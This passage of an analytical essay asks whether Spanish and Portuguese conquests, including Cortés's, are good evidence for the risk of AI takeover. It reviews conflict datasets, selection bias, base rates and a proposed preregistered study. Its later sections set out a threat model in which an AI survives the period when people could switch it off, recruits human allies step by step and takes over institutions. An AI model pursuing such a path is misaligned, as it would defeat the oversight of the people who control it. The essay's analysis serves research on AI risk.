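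MacDonald built the list to study violence against civilians, and found that three quarters of the states in these wars had targeted civilians, compared with less than a third in wars between states. MacDonald's earlier book, *Networks of Domination*, is more relevant to who wins. According to McAllister's (2015) introduction to a discussion of the book, MacDonald thinks military power alone cannot explain nineteenth-century conquests. In MacDonald's view, conquerors did best where they already had ties to local people who would work with them and where the local elite was divided. Clive had both advantages in Bengal, while Cortés had to find his allies after he landed.

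### Why some armies fall apart

Jason Lyall's Project Mars is meant to correct the bias towards Western wars in older lists. It covers 229 belligerents in 252 wars between 1800 and 2011, according to Our World in Data's *Wars ranked by death toll, 1800-2011* (2024), and its threshold is only 500 battle deaths. It includes only conventional wars, in which armies fought each other openly.

Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020) examines why some armies fight much better than others. It finds that when a state treats some of its ethnic groups worse than others, its soldiers desert and change sides more often, its casualties are higher, and it relies more on force to make soldiers fight. A reviewer for ISSF, an online forum on international security, explains that commanders' distrust also does damage, because they separate units to stop them plotting together and choose worse tactics as a result.

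Project Mars offers the best statistical support for a claim that Kokotajlo and his critics both make about Mexico, that an empire can be much weaker than its numbers suggest if many of its subjects want it to fall. But it cannot be used to estimate how often a small group of outsiders manages to exploit such divisions. Its data start almost three centuries after Cortés, and its restriction to conventional wars would exclude much of the fighting that stopped Spain in southern Chile and northern Mexico.

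### Which countries did Europeans colonize?

Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016), in *Who was colonized and when?*, find that western European powers were less likely to colonize societies with a long history of farming and government and more advanced technology in 1500, and tended to colonize them later if they did so at all. An earlier version of the study, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012), covers 111 present-day countries, which have about 95 per cent of the world's population outside Europe. Europeans colonized 92 of them, or 83 per cent.

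Countries further from Europe by sea were also more likely to escape colonization. Malaria delayed colonization but had no statistically clear effect on whether it eventually happened, which matches the history of tropical Africa. *Land productivity and colonization*, a later study of 136 countries, found that the natural productivity of the land also played a part, as we would expect if Europeans chose their targets for the rewards.

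In the Americas, the large centralised states fell first, which seems to contradict the main result. The explanation may be that the Aztecs and Incas had rulers and tax systems but no steel or guns, while the states that stayed independent in Asia had all four. Ertan and colleagues make a similar distinction. A well-run state may be easier to take over once its army is defeated, but it may also be better at raising an army strong enough to prevent that.

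The figure of 83 per cent is the share of countries that Europeans colonized at any point in more than four centuries, however many times they had failed before, so the success rate per attempt could have been much lower. If each country faced five separate attempts, each with the same chance of success, a success rate of 30 per cent per attempt would be enough to produce the 83 per cent. With ten attempts per country, it would take only 16 per cent, and with twenty, less than 9 per cent. Nobody knows the true number of attempts, and it must have varied enormously.

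Counting by modern country also leaves out much of the history. Chile counts as colonized, although the Mapuche kept the Spanish out of much of the south. Ethiopia counts as colonized because Italy occupied it from 1936 to 1941, so its earlier victory at Adwa is not counted. Taiwan counts as never colonized, although the Dutch ruled part of it until Koxinga drove them out. Russia ruled seven of the 19 countries that western Europe is counted as never having colonized, and Japan ruled two. Ertan and colleagues tried several other ways of classifying doubtful cases, and their main findings held up. But those findings are about which societies were more vulnerable, not the odds that a particular expedition would succeed.

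### A list that begins in 1500

*Early Modern War Dataset 1.0*, compiled by the political scientist Christopher Fettweis, covers Cortés's lifetime and lists wars around the world with the winner of each. Among wars that began between 1500 and 1525, it has twelve that Fettweis classes as colonial and in which Spain or Portugal was the colonial power. The colonial power won all twelve.

A success rate of 100 per cent is suspicious. *Warfare, 1500-1816* (Fettweis 2025), the guide to the data, sets the lowest level of intensity at 1,000 to 10,000 people killed in action per year, which excludes most small expeditions that failed. The data omit Hernández de Córdoba's defeat in Yucatán, Ponce de León's in Florida, Afonso's at Aden, and both Portuguese defeats by Ming fleets. Other failures are not counted separately because they were part of longer wars. Afonso's disaster at Calicut, for example,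 falls within a war of 1500–13 that counts as a Portuguese victory.

The threshold is also easier to meet for a famous conquest. Where no death toll survives, Fettweis estimates one, usually from the size of the armies. He includes Cuba even though he describes its casualties as unclear, and in his note on Guatemala he mentions the "standard Spanish failure to record atrocities". Eight of the twelve wars have "conquest" in their names, a word historians generally apply to an invasion only after it has succeeded.

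The list also seems to make a simpler mistake by counting one attack twice. It has a Portuguese conquest of Brava in 1506, which it places in Cape Verde, and a Portuguese victory at Barawa in Somalia in 1507. Brava is the Portuguese name for Barawa, and the first entry also mentions the Swahili coast. Fettweis expects errors of this kind and asks readers to send corrections. Five of the twelve entries cite no source, and according to the guide, such entries rely mainly on Wikipedia.

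Removing the duplicate leaves eleven victories. Adding eight failures from the same years (Ojeda, Nicuesa, Hernández de Córdoba, Ponce de León, Pizarro's first voyage, Aden, and the two battles with the Ming) lowers the success rate from 100 per cent to 58 per cent. This shows how much a few added cases can change the rate, but 58 per cent is not a serious estimate, because it mixes whole wars with single voyages and more failures are certainly missing.

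Better-known datasets have errors too. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* finds that more than 30 per cent of the 95 wars between states in the Correlates of War list need a correction to at least one basic fact, such as who took part or who won, even though scholars have studied those wars far more closely than the colonial ones.

Several newer projects reach further back or cover more of the world:

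- Miller and Bakar, in *Conflict Events Worldwide Since 1468BC*, record the place, participants and outcome of individual battles. Soto would do well in such a list because he won at Mabila, although his expedition failed.
- *War Dummies* (2024) covers 548 armed encounters in 50 wars between 1566 and 1812, but only those that involved the Dutch.
- Noonan and Teorell (2023), in *The Historical Conflict Dataset (HCD) v1.0*, merge several lists for 1816–1945 and recognise many more non-Western states. They keep the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.
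- Seshat, a databank of past societies, records which weapons and defences each society had. Peter Turchin and colleagues used it in *Rise of the War Machines* (2021) to study how military technology spread from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. They found that world population, contact between regions, and advances such as iron-working and horse riding predicted it well, while the size of individual states did not. The study explains who had which weapons, and does not count who attacked whom or with what success.

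### "19 times, out of 21 attempts"

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's June 2020 talk, a commenter recalled reading somewhere that India had been conquered "19 times, out of 21 attempts. Or something like that." That would be a success rate of about 90 per cent. The commenter gave no source, and web searches did not find one.

The figure is very unlikely to be right. It allows for only two failures in the whole of Indian history, but the Delhi sultanate survived at least four Mongol invasions between 1299 and 1306 alone. Alexander the Great also turned back in the Punjab, and Aurangzeb defeated the East India Company. Someone could defend the figure by classifying the Mongol invasions as raids and the company's war as a trade dispute, but such loose definitions would allow almost any count of India's conquests. Most of India's successful conquerors also came from neighbouring regions and knew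 the country well, so even an accurate figure would be weak evidence about strangers like Cortés.

### Where would Cortés fit?

Even with perfect records, Cortés's conquest would be hard to classify in these datasets. Suppose the Aztec empire had five million people and 100,000 warriors. If his side was the 500 men who landed with him, the empire was about a million times as strong by Arreguin-Toft's measure, even after its score is halved. If his side was Spain, which had perhaps seven million people and tens of thousands of soldiers, the two were too evenly matched for the war to count as unequal.

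Including the native allies causes a different problem, because Arreguin-Toft excludes wars in which the balance of forces moved sharply towards equality during the fighting. That rule makes sense for a study of lopsided wars, but Cortés won by making the forces more equal. Kokotajlo and Shulman worry about weak attackers who recruit enough local support to win, and the rule would remove those attackers from the count.

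The available success rates therefore belong to groups quite unlike Cortés's. States that greatly outmatched their opponents on paper won between about 50 and 90 per cent of their wars, depending on the period. The much weaker sides won between about 10 and 50 per cent, mostly while defending their homes. Between 58 and 100 per cent of the Spanish and Portuguese ventures from 1500 to 1525 on the lists above succeeded, though a fuller search for failures would probably reduce the lower figure. There is no figure for small parties trying to seize a large state they have only just met. Kokotajlo may be right that Cortés had more than a 10 per cent chance without smallpox, but we can't test that with any of these datasets.

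## What would a fair sample of contact episodes look like?

A historian could design a study to supply the missing success rate. The main difficulty is that everyone already knows how the famous cases ended. A researcher who has read about Mexico and Florida could, in good faith, define "attempted conquest" in a way that includes Mexico and excludes Florida. Medical researchers guard against this by preregistration, which means publishing the rules of a trial before collecting any results, and a study of contact episodes could do the same.

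### Rules to fix in advance

The researcher first has to decide whether to count attempts or campaigns. An attempt is one expedition, and a campaign is the whole series of attempts on the same target. In 1493 the Spanish monarchs agreed that Alonso de Lugo should conquer Tenerife, in the Canary Islands. The islanders destroyed most of his army the next year, but he came back with another and had taken the island by 1496. That is one success in two attempts, or one in one campaign. Somebody about to set out would want to know the odds per attempt, but the people defending the island would care more about the odds for the whole campaign.

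Mixing the two can badly distort the result. Suppose that attackers always keep trying until they win, and that each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. If a researcher works out a success rate for each campaign and then averages those rates, the result is about 26 per cent, because every campaign that won at the first attempt counts as 100 per cent. Dividing all the successes by all the attempts avoids this.

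The rule for including attempts in the study should set a limit in years on earlier contact, since contact episodes involve societies with which the outsiders have had little or no earlier dealing. A limit of twenty years since the start of regular contact would be arbitrary but clear. It would exclude both conquests of China and the battle of Plassey. It would also exclude Tenerife itself, because Europeans had been raiding the Canaries for more than a century. The rule should not require a minimum number of deaths, because that would remove most of the small failures.

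People can disagree about whether an expedition that starved on the way had tried to conquer anyone. The study could avoid settling this by recording whether each expedition set out, landed, and met a large state. Narváez's expedition, for example, landed in Florida but never met one. Readers could then calculate the success rate from whichever stage they thought was the right starting point.

Outcomes need definitions that two people could apply separately and usually agree on. These would do as a start:

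| Outcome | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting rule | The outsiders or their successors govern most of the society 25 years after landing | Pizarro in Peru |
| Foothold | They still hold a base after 25 years but do not govern the society around it | Afonso in Goa |
| Withdrawal | They leave within 25 years, and most of them survive | Almagro in Chile |
| Destruction | Most of them die or end up as captives | Narváez in Florida |

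The study should record absorption in a separate column, because it can accompany any of the other outcomes. The Manchus governed China for centuries and still lost their language. Gonzalo Guerrero, a Spanish sailor shipwrecked in Yucatán in 1511, never ruled, but he married into a Maya family and refused to leave when Cortés arrived. The study could check whether, a century after contact, the outsiders' descendants mainly spoke the local language and followed the local religion.

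Some cases will be hard to classify. About half of Soto's people survived, so his expedition could count as either a withdrawal or a destruction. When the two coders disagree, the study should publish the results under each classification. Whoever scores the defenders' strength should use evidence about the period before the landing, because an empire that fell within two years will look fragile in hindsight.

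### The Spanish Crown's licences

A sampling frame is the list from which a researcher draws cases, and the best kind is made before the outcomes are known. The Spanish Crown produced something close to this by authorising expeditions through contracts called *capitulaciones*, which set out where the leader could go, what he had to do there, and what he would receive in return.

The historian José Luis Cortés, in *El esclavo negro, colonizador de América*, counts 75 of these licences from the sixteenth century. Milagros del Vas Mingo printed the same number in a 1986 collection, so a study could include all of them rather than a sample. There were probably others. Gambín García, in *De Colón a Alonso de Lugo*, compares fifteen licences from before 1505 and reports that the texts of two, for La Palma and Tenerife, are lost. Gambín García reconstructed their main terms from surviving royal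 orders that put them into effect. Other lost licences may have left similar traces.

Some contracts defined failure in advance. José Luis Cortés found, in a study of the enslaved Africans whom leaders could take with them, often tax-free, that the Crown sometimes withdrew the tax break if the venture failed. Jorge de Quintanilla had three years from 1565 to make his discovery, or he would owe 30 ducats for each of 50 slaves. In 1536, when the usual fee was 2 ducats per slave, Juan Pacheco would have owed 10 if he failed. A researcher could therefore judge many expeditions against their leaders' promises as well as against a modern definition of conquest.

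No published study seems to have traced all 75 licences to their results. José Luis Cortés notes that not every contract achieved its aims, and names the holders of the 31 licences that mention slaves, dated from 1520 to 1596. Those 31 would make a good pilot study, because a clause about slaves is not a record of success. The names include Pizarro and Soto, but also several men whose failures are much less famous:

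- Felipe Gutiérrez took colonists to the Caribbean coast of Panama, where most of them starved in 1536.
- Diego Gutiérrez died fighting the inhabitants of Costa Rica in 1544.
- Francisco de Orellana had already travelled the length of the Amazon, and died there in 1546 while trying to found a colony.
- Diego Fernández de Serpa died in battle in Venezuela in 1570.
- Pedro Maraver de Silva failed to find El Dorado under a licence of 1568, obtained another in 1574, and died on the second expedition.

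The list also includes successes. Pedro de Heredia founded Cartagena in 1533, and Spain kept it for almost three centuries. Jiménez de Quesada conquered the Chibchas under a licence held by Alonso de Lugo's son Pedro.

The entry rule would have to exclude licences that did not lead to an attempted conquest. Antonio de Sepúlveda, who obtained a licence in 1572, is best known for trying to drain a Colombian lake for its gold. Pedro Ponce de León received a licence for New Mexico in 1596, but the Crown changed its mind and he never went. Gambín García's comparison shows that most of the early American licences were for exploration and barter. Counting those voyages as failed conquests would make the success rate look much too low.

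Finding out what happened to the rest would take years of archival work, but the documents could make it possible. Diego Fernández Sotelo (1989), in *El sistema de capitulaciones en el descubrimiento y conquista del Nuevo Mundo*, explains that each licence led to a series of private contracts with bankers, shipowners, suppliers, soldiers and craftsmen, many of them signed before a notary. The Crown also appointed treasury officials to travel with each expedition and protect its share of the profits. An expedition that vanished would have sent no report home, but it could still have left dozens of contracts.

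### What the licences miss

This frame omits the conquest of Mexico. It includes Hernán Cortés, but del Vas Mingo (1985) shows that he received his licence after he had delivered the Aztec empire to the king. The licence was for finding a sea passage north of the Strait of Magellan, and the resulting voyages explored the coast of Lower California. Anyone who relied on the licences alone would record Cortés as an unsuccessful explorer rather than a conqueror.

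Many other expeditions had only the permission of a governor or viceroy in the Americas. Among the Spanish cases considered here, successes lacked a Crown licence more often than failures did. Of the dozen failures between 1509 and 1561 in the earlier table, seven had a Crown licence. The exceptions were Hernández de Córdoba, Pizarro's first two voyages, Coronado and Luna. Of nine successful conquests from the same period, only three had one, those of Peru, Yucatán and the Chibcha lands. Men acting on local authority or their own initiative conquered Cuba, Mexico, the Purépecha state, Guatemala, north-western Mexico and central Chile.

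The numbers are small, but they suggest that a count based on Crown licences would understate how often Spaniards succeeded. A plausible reason is that men already living in the Americas could hear rumours, send scouts and choose the most promising target nearby, while people who negotiated in Spain often asked for places that nobody had seen properly. A fair sample would also need the governors' permits, which are scattered across many archives.

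The rules also changed partway through. In another article of the same year, del Vas Mingo treats Philip II's ordinances of 1573 as the point when an unsteady policy became consistent. The ordinances required officials to write "pacification" instead of "conquest", so a search for "conquest" would miss many later expeditions.

Economists have already assembled some of the data such a study would need. In *The Colonial Origins of State Capacity*, Besley and Reynal-Querol (2023) match areas of Latin America with the men who conquered them and find a link between the conquerors' education and how brightly those areas were lit at night in 2010, a common measure of development. Starting from conquered areas suits that question, but a researcher who wanted a success rate would have to start from everyone who set out, including those who failed.

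Even if all 75 licences were usable, they would give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 15 of the expeditions had succeeded, the estimate would be 20 per cent, with a margin of error from about 12 to 30 per cent.

### The Portuguese India fleets

Portugal sent a fleet to India almost every year, and clerks and chroniclers listed the ships and captains. The fire after the 1755 Lisbon earthquake destroyed much of the original archive, so historians depend on lists that survived elsewhere. Domingues, Mead and colleagues are comparing 26 of these sources in *Armadas da India 1497-1650*. They warn that the lists sometimes contradict each other, and that many of the early entries may have been compiled later from old men's memories.

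One of the fullest lists is in the British Library. Azevedo e Silva (1996), in *A Carreira da Índia, à luz de um códice da British Library*, counts 999 ships that left Lisbon between 1497 and 1653. Of these, 63 turned back safely, 58 were lost on the way out and 878 reached India. Of the ships that reached India, 127 stayed there in service, 88 were lost in Asian waters or on the way home, and 663 returned. In total, 146 ships were lost, or 14.6 per cent. Historians disagree even on the number of wrecks, which Domingues and colleagues put at around 220.

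These lists include fleets regardless of what happened to them, as a sampling frame should. But they record what happened to the ships, and a ship could come home full of pepper after its soldiers had lost a battle. A researcher could draw fleets at random and use chronicles and letters to find every port where each one traded, made threats or attacked. This sample would still miss attacks launched from bases in Asia, including Afonso's on Malacca and Aden.

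Neither frame covers the Dutch, the French or the English, though royal and company charters could fill some of that gap. Non-European expansion is a bigger omission. In 1293 Kublai Khan sent a large fleet to Java to punish a king who had mistreated his envoy. The king was dead by the time it arrived. His son-in-law, Raden Wijaya, persuaded the invaders to help him defeat a rival, then turned on them and drove them out. The state he founded, Majapahit, became the strongest in the region. This was the reverse of what happened in Mexico, where the outsiders came to dominate their local allies. A sample that contained only Europeans would make the Mexican result look more typical than it may have been.

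### How repeated attempts change the odds

Suppose that every attempt on a target has the same chance of success, *p*, and that earlier attempts make no difference to later ones. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1 and there are 20 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Defenders who beat nine invasions out of ten would probably still lose their country if the invaders could keep trying.

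The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones rarely are. Attackers learn from failure and can return with more men. According to History News Network, the king gave Soto the right to govern Florida, which had "confounded others before him", and Soto spent his fortune from Peru on the largest and best-equipped army yet raised for the Americas. His chances were surely better than Ponce de León's. But defenders learn too, as the Mapuche and the people of Aden did.

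Some targets also remain much harder than others. If nobody can conquer a particular swamp, the twentieth expedition will fail just as the first did. The table gives the chance of at least one success under three sets of invented assumptions, each giving the first attempt a 10 per cent chance.

| Number of attempts | Every attempt has a 10% chance | Each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a fifth | Half of all targets are impossible, and attempts on the rest have a 20% chance |
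|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 37% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 40% | 49% |

When defenders learn, most of the risk comes from the early attempts, and the last ten add only three percentage points to the chance of an eventual success. Under the assumptions in the last column, ten failures in a row raise the chance that the target is one of the impossible ones to 90 per cent. If attackers learned faster than defenders, the chance of an eventual success would rise above the figures in the second column.

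The lower rows matter only to an attacker who can survive defeat. The Spanish Crown could, because its contractors bore most of the costs. But King Sebastian of Portugal lost his life and his army in Morocco. For an attacker in his position, only the chance of success on a single attempt matters, however likely a long campaign would have been to succeed.

### An illustrative tally

The table below sorts 32 Spanish and Portuguese attempts that began between 1507 and 1541 by how much control they won. It is not a fair sample, because the cases were chosen either because Kokotajlo or his critics found them useful or because well-known histories describe them, and the three famous conquerors account for a large share of them. The table is useful for seeing how much the success rate depends on the definition of success, but not for estimating the true rate.

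| Result | Attempts | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Lasting rule over a society | Cuba, Mexico, the Purépecha state, Guatemala, north-western Mexico, Peru (1532), the Chibcha lands, Yucatán (1540s) | 8 |
| Lasting foothold | Goa (November 1510), Malacca, Hormuz (1515), central Chile | 4 |
| Temporary control | Hormuz (1507), Goa (February 1510), Yucatán (1530s), Soto, Coronado | 5 |
| No real control | Ojeda, Nicuesa, Calicut, Aden, Hernández de Córdoba, Ponce de León, China (1521 and 1522), Pizarro's first two voyages, Ayllón, Yucatán (1527), Narváez, Alvarado in the northern Inca lands, Almagro | 15 |

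Soto and Coronado are in the third row because each forced local people to obey him for months at a time. Soto did it by seizing chiefs, and Coronado by occupying Pueblo towns on the Rio Grande for two winters.

The 32 attempts had 19 separate targets, if south-eastern North America counts as one. The share of successes depends on both the definition and whether the unit is an attempt or a target.

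| What counts as success | Share of 32 attempts | Share of 19 campaigns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lasting rule over a society | 25% | 42% |
| Lasting rule or a lasting foothold | 38% | 63% |
| Any control, even if temporary | 53% | 74% |

The same events can therefore give a success rate of 25 per cent or 74 per cent. Someone could make conquest look easy by counting campaigns and including every ruler who briefly paid tribute, or hard by counting attempts and accepting only the outright conquest of a society. Neither choice requires misreporting any facts, so researchers need to set the counting rules before they start.

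Individual judgments change the figures less. Kokotajlo regards Malacca as a state that Afonso conquered, and moving it to the top row would raise the lowest figure from 25 to 28 per cent. Adding four expeditions from the list of licences (Heredia's foothold at Cartagena and the failures of Orellana and the two Gutiérrezes) would instead lower it to 22 per cent. Searching the governors' permits might well raise it again.

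## Do the failures weaken the case that AI could take over?

A reader of Kokotajlo's post brought up Ponce de León's defeat in Florida and said that only a careful catalogue of every armed expedition to the Americas could answer the charge of selection bias. Kokotajlo guessed that for every success there had been one or two failures that took a similar investment to launch. In the illustrative tally of 32 attempts, three fell short for every outright conquest, or 1.7 for every success if lasting footholds count as successes, so his guess was a little optimistic but not wildly wrong. He thought his conclusion would hold unless he was off by orders of magnitude.

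Whether the failures weaken the case depends on which conclusion he means. He wrote the post to answer a view he had heard from the researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others, that a conqueror must first be stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés succeeded without being that strong, so he is a counterexample even though expeditions to Florida failed.

But Kokotajlo also said in his reply about the failures that we should be "reasonably worried" about an AI with advantages like those of the Spaniards. This is a claim about likelihood, so the failures count against it, but not by much yet. A one-in-four chance of losing your country is still alarming, and the tally would have to be badly unrepresentative for the true figure to be one in a thousand.

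Other writers make less effort to separate what is possible from what is likely. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* matches thirteen AI risks with cases in which "a similar pattern has already caused serious harm", so it selects on the outcome by design. Its examples of takeover include Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Normans, the Manchus, rabbits in Australia, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after the board dismissed him in 2023. The list shows that several kinds of newcomer or insider have gained control that others could not easily reverse. But it leaves out everyone who had a similar advantage and failed, so a reader who sees only the successes may well conclude that takeovers are common.

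### Special causes on both sides

Defenders of the argument can reply that many expeditions failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI. Narváez's men starved and Barreto's died of fever, but software can't starve or get sick. Narváez had no interpreter, but current AI models know most major human languages. These are fair points, but an AI needs chips and electricity. Until it controls both, it depends on the people it might want to overthrow, much as Soto's army depended on other people's maize.

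The successes had special causes too. Among Mexico, Peru and the dozen failed Spanish expeditions listed earlier, two of 14 attempts succeeded, or 14 per cent. A defender who drops the nine failures caused by hunger, disease, shipwreck or the lack of a rich state to seize is left with two successes in five, or 40 per cent. A critic can then drop Mexico because of smallpox and Peru because of the civil war, leaving none in three. Both exclude cases for unusual circumstances, but each excludes only the cases that count against their view. It would be fairer to ask of every case, success or failure, whether an AI would face similar circumstances.

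When the same reader objected that the conquests had depended on a few exceptional people, Kokotajlo agreed that Cortés and his interpreter Marina were unusually capable, but said he was not worried about an AI less capable than they were. If conquest requires rare talent, most human expeditions will fail for lack of it, but an AI that had the talent would have it in every copy. This argument accounts well for the failure of a poor leader like Narváez. It accounts less well for the failures of Soto, and of Afonso at Aden, because both were among the most experienced commanders of their time.

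*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that a superintelligence would have a far larger advantage in foresight than Cortés had. If so, we can learn little about it from either the defeats or the victories of men with a modest advantage. Kokotajlo cited the conquistadors to show that a modest advantage could be enough, so they are not needed in an argument that assumes an enormous one.

### Winning allies step by step

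The failures are more informative when compared with Kokotajlo's model of takeover, in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. He estimated from his reading that Cortés won seven pitched battles against forces five to fifty times the size of his own before first reaching Tenochtitlan. Even so, he thought any city-state on the route could have wiped out the Spaniards by attacking continuously for several days. Diplomacy kept them alive until they had allies. After the Aztec capital fell, Cortés sent armies of mostly local warriors against neighbouring states.

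In the discussion after the June 2020 talk, one participant compared this process to an epidemic. If each patient infects more than one other person, the number of people who catch the disease depends mainly on how many there are to infect. Similarly, if a newcomer's advantage is big enough for each victory to lead to another, the size of the conquest may depend mostly on the size of the society. Kokotajlo had thought of the conquistadors' advantage as a multiplier that let them beat empires 10,000 times their size, but he gave up that idea after reading the comment.

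The failures fit Kokotajlo's model, as an invented example shows. Suppose a newcomer has to win five contests in a row. If its chance in each is 50 per cent, it will win all five about 3 per cent of the time. If it gains allies after every victory, and they raise its chances to 60, 70, 80 and then 90 per cent, it will win all five about 15 per cent of the time. Half of all attempts still end at the first contest, but a newcomer that survives the first two has about an even chance of winning the rest. We should therefore expect many early failures and a few enormous successes, which roughly matches the Spanish record. The failures also suggest that the best time to stop a newcomer is before it has many allies.

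The table lists what the process seems to need, with cases where each condition was present or missing.

| Condition | Present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Enough supplies to survive until the first alliance | Cortés in 1519 | Narváez in Florida |
| A way to negotiate | Cortés, through two interpreters | Narváez, who relied on gestures |
| Strong local factions that want outside help | Tlaxcala, and Mir Jafar in Bengal | The Portuguese in Ming China |
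| Gains that carry over to the next contest | Pizarro, after he captured Atahualpa | Soto, whose captive chiefs had no authority over their neighbours |
| Institutions that a newcomer can take over | The Aztec and Inca empires | The Mapuche and the Chichimecs |
| Allies who do not turn on the newcomer | Tlaxcala after 1521 | Kublai Khan's army in Java |

An AI would probably find several of these conditions in the modern world. It could talk to almost anyone, rival companies and governments would have reasons to want its help, and most countries have institutions that people are used to obeying. It is much harder to say whether the AI would survive the early stages, when people could still switch it off, or whether its human allies would stay loyal once they saw how powerful it had become.

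In the discussion after the talk, one participant cited Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* for the point that indigenous peoples looked for outside allies to balance the strongest local power. If that is the main reason people help a newcomer, they should turn against it once it becomes the strongest power. That happened in Java, but in Mexico the allies seem to have realised too late that they were dealing with a new kind of ruler. Kokotajlo's model works only where newcomers gain allies faster than they alarm them.

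Another participant asked why nobody had ever conquered the whole world if each conquest made the next one easier. Kokotajlo replied that nobody has all the money either, even though having money makes it easier to get more. Large empires also have trouble communicating over long distances and keeping their people loyal. Someone else suggested that premodern empires levelled off at around 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. The Qing ruled well over 100 million for more than two centuries, so that ceiling can't be right, but distance and disloyalty did limit many empires. An AI whose copies communicated instantly and shared the same goals might escape both limits. In Kokotajlo's scenario of AIs that compete fiercely with each other, disloyalty would be a limit again.

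### Which comparisons count?

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett wanted to replace hand-picked comparisons, such as the one between AIs and chimpanzees, with base rates. David Manheim replied that this would not settle much, because people can always dispute the reference class. The record of conquest supports his point, since the same 32 attempts gave success rates from 25 to 74 per cent.

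Manheim also applied the criticism to Barnett's own forecast that AIs will be part of human society from the start, which Barnett called a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. Manheim answered that someone has to decide which trends will continue and what counts as straightforward, so Barnett was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Manheim was right that extrapolating also means choosing a comparison, in this case between the next few years and the last few. But his reply was a bit harsh, because Barnett had said that the forecast was not an argument.

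Chris Leong, another reader, thought that people need analogies to grasp unfamiliar ideas and proposed offering them in contrasting pairs. A writer would give one comparison, add a plausible alternative, and explain which is closer to AI or where between them AI falls. Cortés and Narváez make a good pair. They fought each other in 1520, and both led a few hundred men into countries they knew almost nothing about. A writer who compares them has to explain why Cortés took an empire while Narváez disappeared at sea, which means discussing interpreters, food and local politics. But a writer can still cheat by choosing a weak alternative. Barnett complained that the podcast that compared AI to a chimpanzee had offered Google Maps as the alternative, which he said was not how informed optimists thought about AI.

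A third reader called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's comparison with one of its own. This reader thought that analogies and reference classes differ only in degree, and that a reference class is better the harder it is for opponents to counter it with another. By that test, early Spanish expeditions are a good reference class for Cortés, but the set of all human conquests is a poor one for AI, because a critic can immediately answer with the history of machines.

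The same rules apply to sceptics. Someone who read only the table of a dozen Spanish failures would conclude that Spain never conquered anything. The Vietcong and the Taliban, whom Patel mentioned to Shulman, are famous because they outlasted a superpower, and most people could not name the many insurgencies that lost. Sceptics who take comfort from the Manchus, who conquered China and ended up speaking Chinese, should also explain why Egypt adopted Arabic after the Arabs conquered it.

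### "But AI is different"

Some critics think the dispute over reference classes is hopeless because people worried about AI will reject any class that gives a low risk. *But AI is Different*, by the pseudonymous writer AgentMa (2026), gives three examples. If a sceptic says that people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, those worried about AI reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any slave. If the sceptic says that humans and chimpanzees do not single-mindedly pursue one goal, they reply that a sufficiently intelligent system might. If the sceptic says that shortages of computing power will slow AI's self-improvement, they reply that a smarter system would find a way around them.

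AgentMa argues that no observation could count against such answers. Believers can say that superintelligence falls outside every sample, assume that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, and invent any other difference they need. AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent. AgentMa adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so nobody should trust an armchair prediction about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

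Vivek S, who replied the same day, accepted that the history of other technologies is a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but thought it a bad guide to whether AI will be able to do all human intellectual work. Electricity and television never did all such work, but there was never any obvious way they could have. For questions like that, he saw no good alternative to reasoning about how AI works, and he recommended humility because all the available methods are weak.

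The best objection comes from Luci, a self-described AI agent who commented on the Substack version of *But AI is Different*. Luci argues that if an unprecedented technology is so hard to predict, the claim that AI is like earlier technologies is as shaky as the claim that it is not. Luci concludes that we should be very uncertain, and that uncertainty is a reason for caution when the possible harm is so large.

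AgentMa is still right that it is tempting to dismiss failures by saying AI is different, and the argument from conquest is especially open to this. Someone who cites Cortés is relying on AI being like a conquistador in some important way, so they cannot then dismiss Narváez on the grounds that AI is nothing like a conquistador. But saying that AI is different is not always evasive. Anyone can check a specific difference such as "an AI does not need food" and see that it matters more to some expeditions than to others, whereas "a sufficiently intelligent system would have found a way" could excuse any failure.

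The same dispute arises over whether AI is a normal technology, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. A gradual change can still produce a new kind of thing. The East India Company, which few people in 1700 would have ranked with the Mughal empire, took a century and a half to go from renting warehouses to collecting Bengal's taxes.

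Bayes' theorem shows why these disagreements last so long. Suppose one person puts the risk of takeover at 1 per cent and another puts it at 50 per cent. If the takeover theory and its rival predict today's evidence equally well, neither person has any reason to change their estimate, however much evidence there is. To learn anything about the risk, they need evidence that the two theories predict differently. Evidence ten times as likely under the takeover theory as under its rival would raise their estimates to about 9 and 91 per cent, though they would still disagree.

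### Stories and evidence

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is an essay about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its main complaint is the lack of such evidence. The three have a stake in the answer, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and, as they note at the start, critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. The book's central claim, as Lawfare quotes it, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This is a much stronger claim than "occasionally possible", and no number of conquistadors could establish it.

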